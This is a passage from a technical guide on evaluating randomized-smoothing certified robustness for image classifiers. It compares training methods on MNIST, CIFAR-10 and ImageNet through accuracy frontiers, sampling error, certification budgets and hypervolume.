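At λ = 40, accuracy is 11.3% at every listed radius, so every correctly classified image keeps its certificate up to radius 2.5. An ordinary classifier loses accuracy as the radius grows, because some of the images it classifies correctly have small certified radii.

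The ACR of 0.432 implies that these radii are close to the maximum possible, which is 3.81 at σ = 1.0. If 11.3% of the images have that radius and the rest count as zero, ACR is 0.113 × 3.81 ≈ 0.431, which matches the reported value up to rounding. This pattern indicates a network that gives every image the same label. The label is almost certainly "1", since 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images show that digit and no other digit makes up more than 10.4% of the set.

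Dividing ACR by clean accuracy gives a quick test for collapse, because the result is the mean radius of the correctly labelled images. It is 1.7 at λ = 0 and 2.0 at λ = 35, then jumps to its maximum possible value of 3.8 at λ = 40. The test also detects collapse in the failed stability-training runs on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, where 10.0% accuracy and an ACR of 0.381 give a mean radius of 3.81.

Jeong and Shin describe this outcome as a desirable property of a trade-off control, since a large enough weight gives the largest possible radius at chance-level accuracy. It does show that the penalty enforces agreement, but a classifier that always gives the same answer requires no training. The MNIST sweep also contains no useful classifiers between λ = 35 and λ = 40, where clean accuracy drops by 70 points.

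The final version of Jeong and Shin's paper contains a different sweep, in which the loss has a separate, fixed entropy weight. The table gives the results from the supplement, again for MNIST at σ = 1.0.

| λ, final loss | Clean accuracy | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 | r = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 96.0% | 39.2% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 41.9% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
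| 10 | 94.1% | 42.4% | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| 15 | 93.6% | 42.6% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 93.0% | 42.1% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| 25 | 73.2% | 27.4% | 6.5% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 44.9% | 17.1% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| 50 | 15.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.3% |

Up to λ = 5, the two versions give nearly the same points at r = 2.0. With the final loss, the curve turns back at λ = 20 and never reaches the early version's 45.6%. A λ value therefore means little unless the author also states the loss. For example, λ = 25 gives 90.5% clean accuracy in one version and 73.2% in the other.

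The collapse is gradual in the final version. Clean accuracies of 73% and 45% would fit a network that no longer predicts some of the ten labels, and predicts fewer of them at the higher weight. At r = 3.0, certified accuracy dips slightly at λ = 25 and then rises to 10.6% at λ = 30, so the dominance rule keeps a classifier that gets more than half of the clean images wrong. At r = 3.5, the rule also keeps λ = 50, which has 15.2% clean accuracy. To prevent this, the experimenter can set a minimum clean accuracy before the sweep and drop every classifier below it.

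### CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5

The early version of Jeong and Shin's paper also has three points for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

| λ | Clean accuracy | r = 0.25 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.75 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.7% | 54.9% | 32.5% | 22.0% | 3.9% | 0.525 |
| 10 | 64.8% | 58.2% | 43.8% | 36.4% | 16.1% | 0.725 |
| 20 | 59.0% | 53.9% | 43.4% | 37.8% | 21.0% | 0.737 |

At r = 1.75, raising λ from 0 to 10 increases certified accuracy by 12.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.9, a gain of about 14 certified points per clean point lost. Raising λ from 10 to 20 adds 4.9 certified points and loses 5.8 clean points, a ratio of about 0.8. At r = 1.0, the ratio for the increase from 10 to 20 falls to 0.2, and at r = 0.75 and below, λ = 10 dominates λ = 20.

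On CIFAR-10, as on MNIST, clean accuracy falls little in the first part of the sweep and much more in the later part. Unlike on MNIST, regularisation raises certified accuracy even at r = 0.25, by 3.3 points with λ = 10. The smaller radii are harder on CIFAR-10, so Gaussian training leaves more images that the classifier labels correctly but with too few votes to certify.

Clean accuracy falls by 5.8 points between λ = 10 and λ = 20, which is too wide a gap to show where the drop begins. A run at λ = 14 would help. If it had about 64% clean accuracy and 19% certified accuracy at r = 1.75, for example, it would give most of the certified accuracy gain of λ = 20 with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy.

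### How to join the points

A staircase shows only the models that someone has trained. Suppose a user needs at least 95.5% clean accuracy on MNIST. In the early sweep, only λ = 0 and λ = 1 qualify, and the better of them has 38.7% certified accuracy at r = 2.0. The staircase stays at 38.7% as the requirement falls from 96.0% towards 95.0%, where λ = 5 qualifies and the staircase rises to 41.8%.

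A straight line between the points for λ = 1 and λ = 5 gives a certified accuracy of 40.25% at a clean accuracy of 95.5%. A system can achieve this on average by tossing a fair coin for each query to decide which of the two smoothed classifiers to use. Its expected clean accuracy is (96.0 + 95.0)/2 = 95.5%, and its expected certified accuracy is (38.7 + 41.8)/2 = 40.25%. The certified accuracy holds even if the attacker sees the result of the toss before choosing the perturbation, because each classifier's certificates cover every perturbation up to r.

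However, the guarantee for an individual image is weaker. If only one of the two classifiers certifies an image, an attacker can resubmit the altered image until the coin selects the other classifier. Only images that both classifiers certify, at most 38.7% of the test set, stay protected however the coin lands. Even an unaltered image may get different labels on different occasions. Tossing the coin once before deployment avoids this, but the user then has just one of the two trained classifiers.

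Tossing the coin for each noisy copy instead produces a single smoothed classifier whose vote shares are averages of the original two. It has an ordinary certificate, but its accuracy need not fall on the line, so it needs its own certification run. For example, at σ = 1.0, a radius of 2.0 requires a share of 0.977. If the correct label has a share of 0.99 under one classifier and 0.96 under the other, the first certifies the image at that radius, but the mixture does not, because its average share is only 0.975.

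Joining classifiers with straight lines can also remove a trained classifier from the frontier. In the early MNIST sweep at r = 2.0, the classifier with λ = 10 has 94.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% certified accuracy. No other trained classifier dominates it, but at the same clean accuracy the line from λ = 5 to λ = 15 reaches 43.0% certified accuracy. A random choice between those two classifiers therefore does slightly better on average.

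The two drawings differ most where the points are far apart. For SmoothMix at 96.0% clean accuracy, the staircase gives 32.6% certified accuracy, while the line between weights of 0 and 1 gives 37.3%. Training another classifier with a weight between these two is more informative than either drawing. For published plots, the staircase is the safer default, with a marker and the value of λ at each trained point. A smooth curve suggests classifiers that may not exist, such as ones with 50% clean accuracy between λ = 35 and λ = 40.

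### When to sweep σ and λ together

A sweep at one noise level gives the frontier for that level only, and a single classifier with another σ may dominate all of it. The table compares the early MNIST sweep with two classifiers that Jeong and Shin trained at lower noise.

| | σ = 0.25, λ = 20 | σ = 0.5, λ = 20 | Highest at σ = 1.0, any λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.5% | 98.9% | 96.4% |
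| r = 0.75 | 96.4% | 95.6% | 87.0% |
| r = 1.0 | 0% | 93.0% | 81.0% |
| r = 1.75 | 0% | 62.9% | 52.9% |
| r = 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 45.6% |

At every listed radius up to 1.75, the classifier with σ = 0.5 dominates the whole sweep at σ = 1.0. A user who needs r = 1.0 is therefore better served by σ = 0.5 than by either λ = 0 or λ = 1 at σ = 1.0. The larger noise level becomes useful only at r = 2.0, because σ = 0.5 cannot certify radii above 1.91.

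Choosing σ before λ can lead to the wrong σ, because the best σ can depend on λ. On CIFAR-10 at r = 1.75, Gaussian training gives 3.9% certified accuracy with σ = 0.5 and 11.8% with σ = 1.0. The larger σ is still better at λ = 10, with 18.4% against 16.1%, but at λ = 20 the smaller σ is better, with 21.0% against 18.9%. The classifier with σ = 0.5 and λ = 20 also has 59.0% clean accuracy, and it dominates all three classifiers with σ = 1.0.

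Leaving one value out of the grid could easily have reversed that conclusion. The final version of the paper omits λ = 20 at σ = 0.5. Among the classifiers that Jeong and Shin list there with consistency regularisation added to Gaussian training, the highest certified accuracy at r = 1.75 is 19.7%. That classifier uses σ = 1.0 and has only 46.3% clean accuracy.

One noise level is enough to show how λ affects a classifier at that σ, but finding the best classifier a method can offer at radius r requires sweeping both λ and σ. Starting with a coarse grid of λ at each σ and refining only near the joint frontier saves time. An experimenter should drop a noise level only after its own curve has turned back, because a larger λ can make that noise level competitive, as in the CIFAR-10 example. Automated search can replace the grid when there are too many combinations to train.

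The values of σ may need refining as well. For r = 2.0 on MNIST, the ceiling is just too low at the published σ of 0.5 and nearly twice what is needed at the next published value, 1.0. A σ of 0.6 raises the ceiling to about 2.3. Since the smallest sufficient σ did best at the other radii in the table, 0.6 is the first value to try.

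## Sampling error, random seeds and the certification budget

A plotted point can move by several percentage points without any change to the training method, because its position also depends on the test images, the training seed and the certification settings.

### The choice of test images

If the test images are a random sample of size m, a measured accuracy a has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/m). At an accuracy of 50%, this is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images and 2.2 for 500. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly 49% to 51% with 10,000 images and from 45.6% to 54.4% with 500.

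Many ImageNet results use only 500 images because certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues took every hundredth image from the 50,000-image validation set. At 110 seconds per image, the subset takes 15 hours and the full set would take 64 days.

MACER's original CIFAR-10 evaluation used 500 consecutive test images, which affected its ranking as well as its scores. The table compares the original ACR figures with those Jeong and Shin measured on the full test set, and includes the best SmoothAdv classifier.

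| σ | MACER, original | MACER, full test set | SmoothAdv, original | SmoothAdv, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.531 | 0.538 | 0.544 |
| 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.691 | 0.709 | 0.717 |
| 1.0 | 0.792 | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.785 |

At every noise level, MACER led in the original evaluation but trails on the full test set. Jeong and Shin attribute the discrepancy to sampling bias, but chance could also explain it. At σ = 1.0, for example, MACER's clean accuracy fell from 45% to 41.4%, which is 1.6 standard errors for a sample of 500 images. SmoothAdv's scores changed much less, and some moved in the opposite direction, so the original comparison may not have used the same images for both methods.

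### Paired tests

Testing two classifiers on the same images cancels much of the sampling error in the difference between their scores, because an unusually easy sample raises both. A paired test uses this by considering only the images on which exactly one classifier certifies the correct label at radius r. If the classifiers are equally good, each of these images is as likely to favour one as the other. Under that assumption, McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

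On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Jeong and Shin report 46% certified accuracy at r = 0.5 for Gaussian training and 48% with consistency regularisation. The difference is about ten images out of 500. If the two figures came from separate samples, their difference would have a standard error of 3.2 points, so a gap of 2 points would be weak evidence. The paired result depends on how many disagreements lie behind the ten images:

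| Certified only with consistency | Certified only with Gaussian training | Probability of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 20 | 20% |

All three rows fit the published percentages, so a reader cannot run the test without the result for each image.

Pairing also helps with larger test sets. Suppose one classifier leads by one percentage point on 10,000 images, with 350 disagreements in its favour and 250 against. The lead is about four standard errors in a paired test, but only 1.4 in a test that treats the samples as independent.

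### Random seeds

A paired test compares two trained networks, but retraining either one with a different random seed would change its weights and score. Jeong and Shin trained each method on MNIST with five seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation of ACR.

| σ | Gaussian | Stability training | MACER | Consistency | SmoothAdv | SmoothAdv with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9108 ± 0.0003 | 0.9152 ± 0.0007 | 0.9201 ± 0.0006 | 0.9300 ± 0.0004 | 0.9322 ± 0.0005 | 0.9318 ± 0.0002 |
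| 0.5 | 1.5581 ± 0.0016 | 1.5719 ± 0.0028 | 1.5899 ± 0.0069 | 1.6653 ± 0.0007 | 1.6872 ± 0.0007 | 1.6901 ± 0.0009 |
| 1.0 | 1.6184 ± 0.0021 | 1.6341 ± 0.0018 | 1.5950 ± 0.0051 | 1.7486 ± 0.0025 | 1.7786 ± 0.0017 | 1.8082 ± 0.0026 |

Most gaps between methods are far larger than the spread across seeds. At σ = 1.0, consistency regularisation has an ACR 0.130 higher than Gaussian training, a gap of about 50 standard deviations. The exception is at σ = 0.25, where adding consistency to SmoothAdv changes ACR by 0.0004, too little to rank the two.

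These figures do not show how much a point on a trade-off plot moves between seeds, because they cover neither clean accuracy nor certified accuracy at a given radius. ACR can stay nearly constant while both change, as it did over much of the MNIST sweep. Jeong and Shin's results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come from single runs.

Even for ACR on MNIST, the five-seed spread may understate how much runs vary. Jeong and Shin's main table lists a single MACER run at σ = 1.0 with an ACR of 1.570, almost five standard deviations below the five-seed mean. This run was not one of the five, because none of five values can lie more than two standard deviations from their mean. It may have differed from those runs in something besides the seed.

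### The effect of n and α on the curve

With α = 0.001, the ceiling on the certified radius rises with the certification budget n as follows:

| n | Ceiling | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

At σ = 0.5, a classifier certified with n = 10,000 has zero certified accuracy at r = 1.75, however robust it is. With n = 100,000, an image can reach that radius with up to nine noisy copies labelled differently. At this radius and the larger n, Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 classifier with λ = 20 has 21.0% certified accuracy, and Gaussian training has 3.9%. If someone certified Jeong and Shin's classifier with n = 10,000 and copied the Gaussian figure from the paper, they would be comparing 0% with 3.9%.

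A smaller budget also lowers the curve at radii below the ceiling, because the lower bound on p_A is further from the observed share. To certify r = 0.5 at σ = 0.5, the correct label needs about 84.5% of the votes with n = 100,000, 85.3% with 10,000 and 87.7% with 1,000. Interpolation between Jeong and Shin's figures for Gaussian training suggests that cutting the budget to 10,000 would lower certified accuracy by about one point, and cutting it to 1,000 by about three.

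If two papers used different budgets, a reader can convert the results from the larger budget to the smaller one. Cohen and colleagues projected the effect of n by keeping the vote shares from 100,000 copies and recalculating the bound as if they had come from fewer. Converting to a larger budget is unreliable when all or nearly all copies agree. If all 10,000 copies agree, for example, the reader cannot tell whether 2 or 20 out of 100,000 would have disagreed.

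The failure probability matters much less at the standard budget. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 lifts the ceiling from 3.81σ to 3.91σ with n = 100,000, and from 1.50σ to 1.70σ with n = 100. Repeating the certification with fresh noise also makes little difference. For the Gaussian-trained classifier at r = 0.5 with n = 100,000, the count should typically change by only two or three images in 10,000.

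The form of the certificate can have a much larger effect. Voráček certified one CIFAR-10 network at σ = 1.0 in two ways, and got an ACR of 0.50 with the usual simple formula and 0.61 with a separate bound on the probability of the runner-up class. That increase is more than half of what Jeong and Shin gained at the same noise level by adding consistency regularisation with λ = 10 to Gaussian training.

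### What α means for a whole test set

The failure probability α applies to each image separately. With α = 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 39% over 500 images and almost 100% over 10,000.

For a plotted accuracy, the relevant question is how many certificates could be false. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a share a of m images passes at radius r, the true certified accuracy on those images is, with probability at least 1 − ρ, no lower than

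(1/(1 − α)) · [a − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)].

With a = 50% and α = ρ = 0.001, this gives 49.8% for 10,000 images and 49.0% for 500. The correction covers only errors in certification, not the uncertainty from the choice of images, which is larger in both cases.

A user who needs every certificate to hold at once can divide α by the number of images. For 10,000 images and an overall failure probability of 0.001, each image gets α = 10⁻⁷. With n = 100,000, this lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

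### Cheaper certification

Most images need fewer than 100,000 noisy copies to test whether they pass at a single radius. An image whose correct label gets half of the votes clearly fails a threshold of 84% after a few hundred copies. But an experimenter who keeps recalculating an ordinary confidence bound and stops once the result is clear will make errors more often than α allows, since each check is another chance to be wrong.

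Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. He constructs them in two ways:

- **Union bound.** Recalculate the interval only when the sample size has doubled, and allow the k-th interval a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to α.
- **Betting.** For each possible value of p_A, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on successive votes at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. The gambler's money would then reach 1/α with probability at most α, so one can rule out the value if it does.

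On a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1.0, the betting method needed an average of 531 copies per image to decide whether it passed at r = 0.5, and 2,130 at r = 2.0. An earlier adaptive method needed 1,976 and 4,623 copies, respectively. The savings vary between networks. After Voráček retrained the network, the betting method needed 2,206 copies at r = 0.5.

The decision gives no radius for the image, so it cannot produce a full radius curve or ACR, but it is enough for a fixed-radius plot. Because the interval is valid at all times, the same copies can serve for both coordinates. Sampling continues until the interval excludes both one half, for clean accuracy, and Φ(r/σ), for certified accuracy.

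Voráček's randomised version of the Clopper–Pearson bound instead raises the ceiling on the certified radius. When the classifier gives all n copies the same label, the method draws a random number w between 0 and 1 and uses (α/w)^(1/n), capped at 1, as the lower bound. The curve then ends in a gradual drop rather than a sharp one. The gain is small at the standard budget, where a typical draw of w = 0.5 raises the largest radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

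*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compared several certification methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The first three rows below are for networks trained with noise, and the last two are for networks trained without it. ISS is an earlier method that chooses a budget for each image.

| Certification | Clean accuracy | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | Seconds per image |
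|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling | 63.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 |
| Betting | 63.6% | 51.2% | 40.9% | 22.0% | 1.2 |
| ISS | 61.2% | 49.9% | 39.3% | 20.0% | 6.6 |
| Standard sampling, no noise in training | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 9.8 |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, no noise in training | 85.4% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% | 0.7 |

The betting results stay within 0.6 points of standard sampling, so betting should preserve any ranking with clearly larger gaps. ISS scores about two points lower throughout. It could still rank classifiers correctly if the experimenter used it for all of them, but a new method certified with ISS would be at a disadvantage against a baseline certified with standard sampling.

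Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, Lin and colleagues' own method, runs the network once on the clean image instead of running it on noisy copies. It uses a linear approximation to estimate how noise would change the class scores, then converts the result into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities. It draws up to 100,000 samples from this distribution, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and uses a lower bound on that share in the usual radius formula. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-power computer, the method was up to 494 times as fast as standard sampling.

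Lin and colleagues present the results as formal guarantees, but their bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. The radius formula needs a bound on how often the actual network returns the label under noise. Their theorem limits one part of the approximation error when the scores vary little, but it does not cover the error from the linear approximation, and the certificate accounts for neither. The linear approximation assumes small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of about 28.

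The last two rows of the table show how large the error can be. For the network trained without noise, direct sampling finds that the smoothed classifier labels only 8.4% of images correctly, so the 85.4% from Laplace-Bridged Smoothing cannot describe the same classifier. That 85.4% is also higher than the 63.4% that sampling gives for the noise-trained network, so mixing the two procedures would reverse the ranking. Scores from Laplace-Bridged Smoothing therefore do not belong on a plot of certified accuracy.

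### What to report beside each point

An author should publish the following with each plotted classifier:

- the number of test images and how they were chosen, such as "every hundredth image";
- n, α, the type of confidence bound and whether the radius uses the simple or the two-class formula;
- the ceiling on the radius, marked on any radius curve;
- the number of training seeds, with each run drawn as its own point, since clean and certified accuracy may move together or in opposite directions;
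- a file with the true label, predicted label, vote count and certified radius for every image.

The file lets readers run paired tests, choose other radii and convert the results to a smaller budget without certifying the classifier again.

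## Deciding whether one method's frontier is higher

A training method produces a different classifier at each setting, so comparing two methods means comparing two sets of points. Fix a radius r, and let q_A(c) be the highest certified accuracy at r among method A's classifiers with clean accuracy of at least c. Plotted against c, this is the staircase through A's frontier. A comparison with method B can support four kinds of statement, listed here from strongest to weakest:

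1. A dominates B. At every c, q_A(c) is at least q_B(c), and at some c it is higher. Nobody who needs radius r has a reason to use B.
2. A is better at a matched clean accuracy. At a value of c chosen in advance, q_A(c) is higher than q_B(c).
3. The staircases cross. A is better over one range of clean accuracy and B over another.
4. A has the higher score on a summary number, such as hypervolume. This ranks methods whose staircases cross, but the ranking depends on how the number weights different parts of the plot.

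### Dominance across a whole sweep

A dominates B if, for each of B's classifiers, A has one that is at least as good on both measures. Jeong and Shin's MNIST experiments at σ = 1.0 allow this test for three versions of their penalty: the cross-entropy form, its KL part alone, and the squared difference between predictions on two noisy copies of an input.

| Penalty | λ | Clean accuracy | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.5 |
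|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 10 | 94.2% | 78.7% | 42.7% | 22.7% |
| Cross-entropy | 20 | 92.5% | 76.3% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
| KL | 20 | 94.0% | 77.7% | 41.2% | 21.4% |
| KL | 50 | 93.4% | 76.8% | 41.3% | 22.6% |
| KL | 100 | 92.7% | 75.4% | 40.4% | 22.6% |
| Squared difference | 20 | 93.6% | 77.1% | 39.5% | 18.4% |
| Squared difference | 50 | 92.5% | 75.5% | 35.7% | 14.5% |
| Squared difference | 100 | 91.5% | 73.8% | 34.6% | 14.3% |

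Jeong and Shin compared the alternatives to a classifier trained with the cross-entropy penalty at λ = 20. That classifier has lower clean accuracy than the KL ones, so it does not dominate them. But the cross-entropy classifier with λ = 10, from their separate sweep, dominates all six alternatives at every listed radius from 0.25 to 2.5.

The result is weak because some margins are small and each row is a single run. The smallest margins are 0.2 points of clean accuracy and 0.1 points of certified accuracy at r = 2.5, or about 20 and 10 test images. The sweeps are also uneven, with nine positive weights for cross-entropy but only three for each alternative, starting at 20. A KL penalty with a weight of 5 might well give a clean accuracy of 95% or more, a range where the comparison has no KL classifier.

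One method can dominate another at the same noise level without having the higher frontier. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, Sun and colleagues report 43.6% clean accuracy for both Gaussian training and CAT-RS. CAT-RS has higher certified accuracy at every listed radius, with 35.2% against 32.6% at r = 1.0 and 17.0% against 9.0% at r = 3.5. However, Gaussian training at σ = 0.5 has 57.2% clean accuracy and 37.2% certified accuracy at r = 1.0, so it dominates the σ = 1.0 CAT-RS classifier at this radius. Sun and colleagues give no ImageNet results for CAT-RS at lower noise levels, so it is unclear which method is better at r = 1.0.

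A method that leads at every radius may also lose that dominance on retraining if some margins are very small. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, Sun and colleagues find their easy-image recipe better than CAT-RS at every radius, but at r = 0.75 its certified accuracy is 48.3% against 48.2%. Over three training runs, the recipe averaged 48.15% at that radius, slightly below the CAT-RS figure.

### Matched clean accuracy

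Published tables seldom list two methods at the same clean accuracy, but a sweep of one method often passes close to a point from another. Jeong and Shin report a SmoothAdv classifier on MNIST at σ = 1.0 with 95.8% clean accuracy and 43.3% certified accuracy at r = 2.0. Their main consistency classifier, with λ = 20, has 92.5% and 44.2%, so neither classifier dominates the other.

In the consistency sweep, λ = 1 gives 96.0% clean and 38.7% certified accuracy, and λ = 5 gives 95.0% and 41.8%. A straight line between these points gives 39.3% certified accuracy at 95.8% clean accuracy, about four points below SmoothAdv. At 43.3% certified accuracy, consistency regularisation has about two points lower clean accuracy than SmoothAdv.

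At r = 1.0, the consistency classifier with λ = 1 has 81.0% certified accuracy against 80.8% for SmoothAdv, and it is also 0.2 points ahead on clean images. These gaps are too small to rank the methods, but SmoothAdv's four-point lead applies only at larger radii. SmoothAdv has the higher certified accuracy of the two from r = 1.25 upwards.

A published claim should compare trained classifiers instead of interpolated values, and their clean accuracies should agree to within a few tenths of a percentage point. The application should determine the target clean accuracy. Otherwise an author can choose the accuracy at which the preferred method has its largest lead.

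### Seven methods on CIFAR-10

The following results from Sun and colleagues are for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 68.7% | 23.7% |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 33.7% |
| MACER | 64.7% | 34.0% |
| Consistency | 64.1% | 35.9% |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 38.5% |
| SmoothMix | 60.6% | 37.6% |
| Easy-image training | 59.3% | 38.9% |

SmoothMix is the only method not on the frontier, because CAT-RS is 1.7 points better on clean accuracy and 0.9 points better on certified accuracy. Retraining would probably not change this. When Sun and colleagues trained the easy-image recipe three times at this noise level, both accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, and the other methods may vary by a similar amount.

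MACER's place on the frontier is less secure because it depends on a 0.3-point lead over SmoothAdv in certified accuracy, which a new random seed could erase. MACER also lies below the line from SmoothAdv to consistency regularisation, which passes through 34.8% certified accuracy at MACER's clean accuracy.

Someone choosing among these seven classifiers can use the table directly. SmoothAdv is the best choice if clean accuracy must be at least 65%, and CAT-RS is the best if 62% is enough. Going from Gaussian training to SmoothAdv lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raises certified accuracy by 10.0. Going from CAT-RS to easy-image training lowers clean accuracy by 3.0 points and raises certified accuracy by only 0.4, which few users would accept.

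But these seven classifiers are only one per method, so they don't show each method's frontier. A different weight might give consistency regularisation 62.3% clean accuracy, and its certified accuracy there could be above or below CAT-RS's 38.5%.

Jeong and Shin's figures for the same dataset, noise level and radius lead to a different verdict.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1.0 |
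|---|---|---|
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 64.8% | 36.4% |
| SmoothAdv, default settings | 64.4% | 33.6% |
| MACER | 64.2% | 34.8% |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 59.0% | 37.8% |
| SmoothAdv, best from a search | 53.1% | 37.2% |

In this table, the consistency classifier with λ = 10 dominates MACER and the default SmoothAdv, and the one with λ = 20 dominates the searched SmoothAdv. In Sun and colleagues' table, consistency regularisation dominates neither method. The clean accuracies of consistency at λ = 10, default SmoothAdv and MACER each differ by at most one point between the two tables, but that is enough to reverse their order. In both tables, consistency regularisation has about two more points of certified accuracy at r = 1.0 than the other two, at a similar clean accuracy.

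Even in Jeong and Shin's results, the dominance ends at larger radii. At r = 1.75, the searched SmoothAdv classifier has 24.0% certified accuracy, three percentage points more than consistency regularisation with λ = 20, and is back on the frontier.

### Where frontiers cross

When neither method dominates, the useful result is the range of clean accuracy where each leads. Salman and colleagues trained SmoothAdv classifiers with two attacks, PGD (projected gradient descent) and DDN (decoupled direction and norm), at the same four attack radii ε. These are their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 with six attack steps and one noisy copy per image.

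| ε | PGD: clean accuracy | PGD: certified at 1.0 | DDN: clean accuracy | DDN: certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 68% | 25% | 65% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 30% | 62% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 62% | 29% | 55% | 35% |
| 2.0 | 63% | 27% | 47% | 35% |

The staircases cross at 62% clean accuracy. For a user who needs more than that, PGD is the better choice, with 30% certified accuracy at up to 67% clean accuracy. If the requirement is 62% or lower, DDN has higher certified accuracy, by one point at 62% and by five points once the requirement falls to 55%.

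The exact crossing is uncertain because the published figures are whole percentages and the order in the middle of the range changes with the number of attack steps. The results are more consistent at the high end of certified accuracy, where DDN reaches 34% or 35% with two, four or ten steps, while PGD reaches between 28% and 32%. Raising ε from 1.0 to 2.0 hardly changed PGD's clean accuracy in the table, so this sweep may not show how far PGD's frontier extends. The searched SmoothAdv classifier that reached 37.2% used PGD with two noisy copies and ten steps.

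Envelopes over σ can also cross, but along the radius axis. For each radius, the next table gives the highest certified accuracy across the three noise levels in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results.

| Radius | Gaussian training | CAT-RS | CAT-RS lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 76.3% | −5.0 |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 68.1% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 58.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 38.5% | 14.7 |
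| 1.5 | 13.1% | 27.1% | 14.0 |
| 2.0 | 6.0% | 19.3% | 13.3 |
| 2.5 | 2.3% | 14.2% | 11.9 |

The envelopes cross between radii of 0 and 0.25, at about 0.2 if one joins the points with straight lines. For a developer who cares only about certified accuracy at one radius, CAT-RS is therefore the better choice if that radius is 0.25 or more.

A developer who also cares about clean accuracy still faces a trade-off at radii beyond the crossing. At r = 0.5, both envelope entries come from classifiers with σ = 0.25. The CAT-RS classifier has 8.8 points more certified accuracy but five points less clean accuracy, so neither classifier dominates the other on the fixed-radius plot. A crossing between envelopes is therefore a different finding from a crossing between frontiers, and an author should state which one a plot shows.

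### Hypervolume

Hypervolume compresses a frontier into one number. Choose a reference point (c₀, q₀), with a low clean accuracy c₀ and a low certified accuracy q₀. The hypervolume is the area of the region that lies above and to the right of the reference point and that at least one classifier in the set matches or dominates. For a single classifier with accuracies (c, q), the region is a rectangle with area

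(c − c₀)(q − q₀),

or zero if either accuracy is below the reference. For a frontier sorted from the highest clean accuracy to the lowest, the area is

Σᵢ (cᵢ − c₀)(qᵢ − qᵢ₋₁),

where the sum starts with q₀ from the reference point. Each classifier adds a strip for the certified accuracy it contributes beyond the one before it.

If A dominates B, A's hypervolume is at least as large as B's from every reference point, but a larger hypervolume does not imply dominance. A's hypervolume adds up q_A(c) − q₀ over all clean-accuracy requirements c above c₀, weighting them equally. Moving c₀ therefore changes which users' requirements are included.

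The table gives the hypervolume of each of the seven CIFAR-10 classifiers at r = 1.0, from three reference points.

| Training method | From (50, 20) | From (60, 20) | From (50, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 69.2 | 32.2 | 0 |
| SmoothAdv | 209.6 | 72.6 | 56.6 |
| MACER | 205.8 | 65.8 | 58.8 |
| Consistency | 224.2 | 65.2 | 83.2 |
| CAT-RS | 227.6 | 42.6 | 104.6 |
| SmoothMix | 186.6 | 10.6 | 80.6 |
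| Easy-image training | 175.8 | 0 | 82.8 |

With the reference point at (50, 20), CAT-RS beats consistency regularisation by 227.6 to 224.2. At (60, 20), CAT-RS loses to consistency regularisation by 42.6 to 65.2, and SmoothAdv ranks first. CAT-RS falls behind because its rectangle is only 2.3 points wide when measured from 60% clean accuracy, compared with 12.3 from 50%. With q₀ = 20, CAT-RS and consistency regularisation switch order at c₀ ≈ 51.3, a value with no special meaning for any application.

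The reference point for hypervolume should be the lowest clean accuracy and the lowest certified accuracy that the user would accept. If the application doesn't set these minimums, the author should calculate hypervolume from several reference points. If the methods' ranking changes between them, that is a sign that the frontiers cross, and it is better to report the crossing.

### Unequal tuning

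Training more classifiers for a method can make its frontier look higher, because an extra classifier never lowers the staircase or the hypervolume. At σ = 0.5, with (50, 20) as the reference point, Sun and colleagues' complete easy-image recipe has a hypervolume of 175.8, well below that of CAT-RS.

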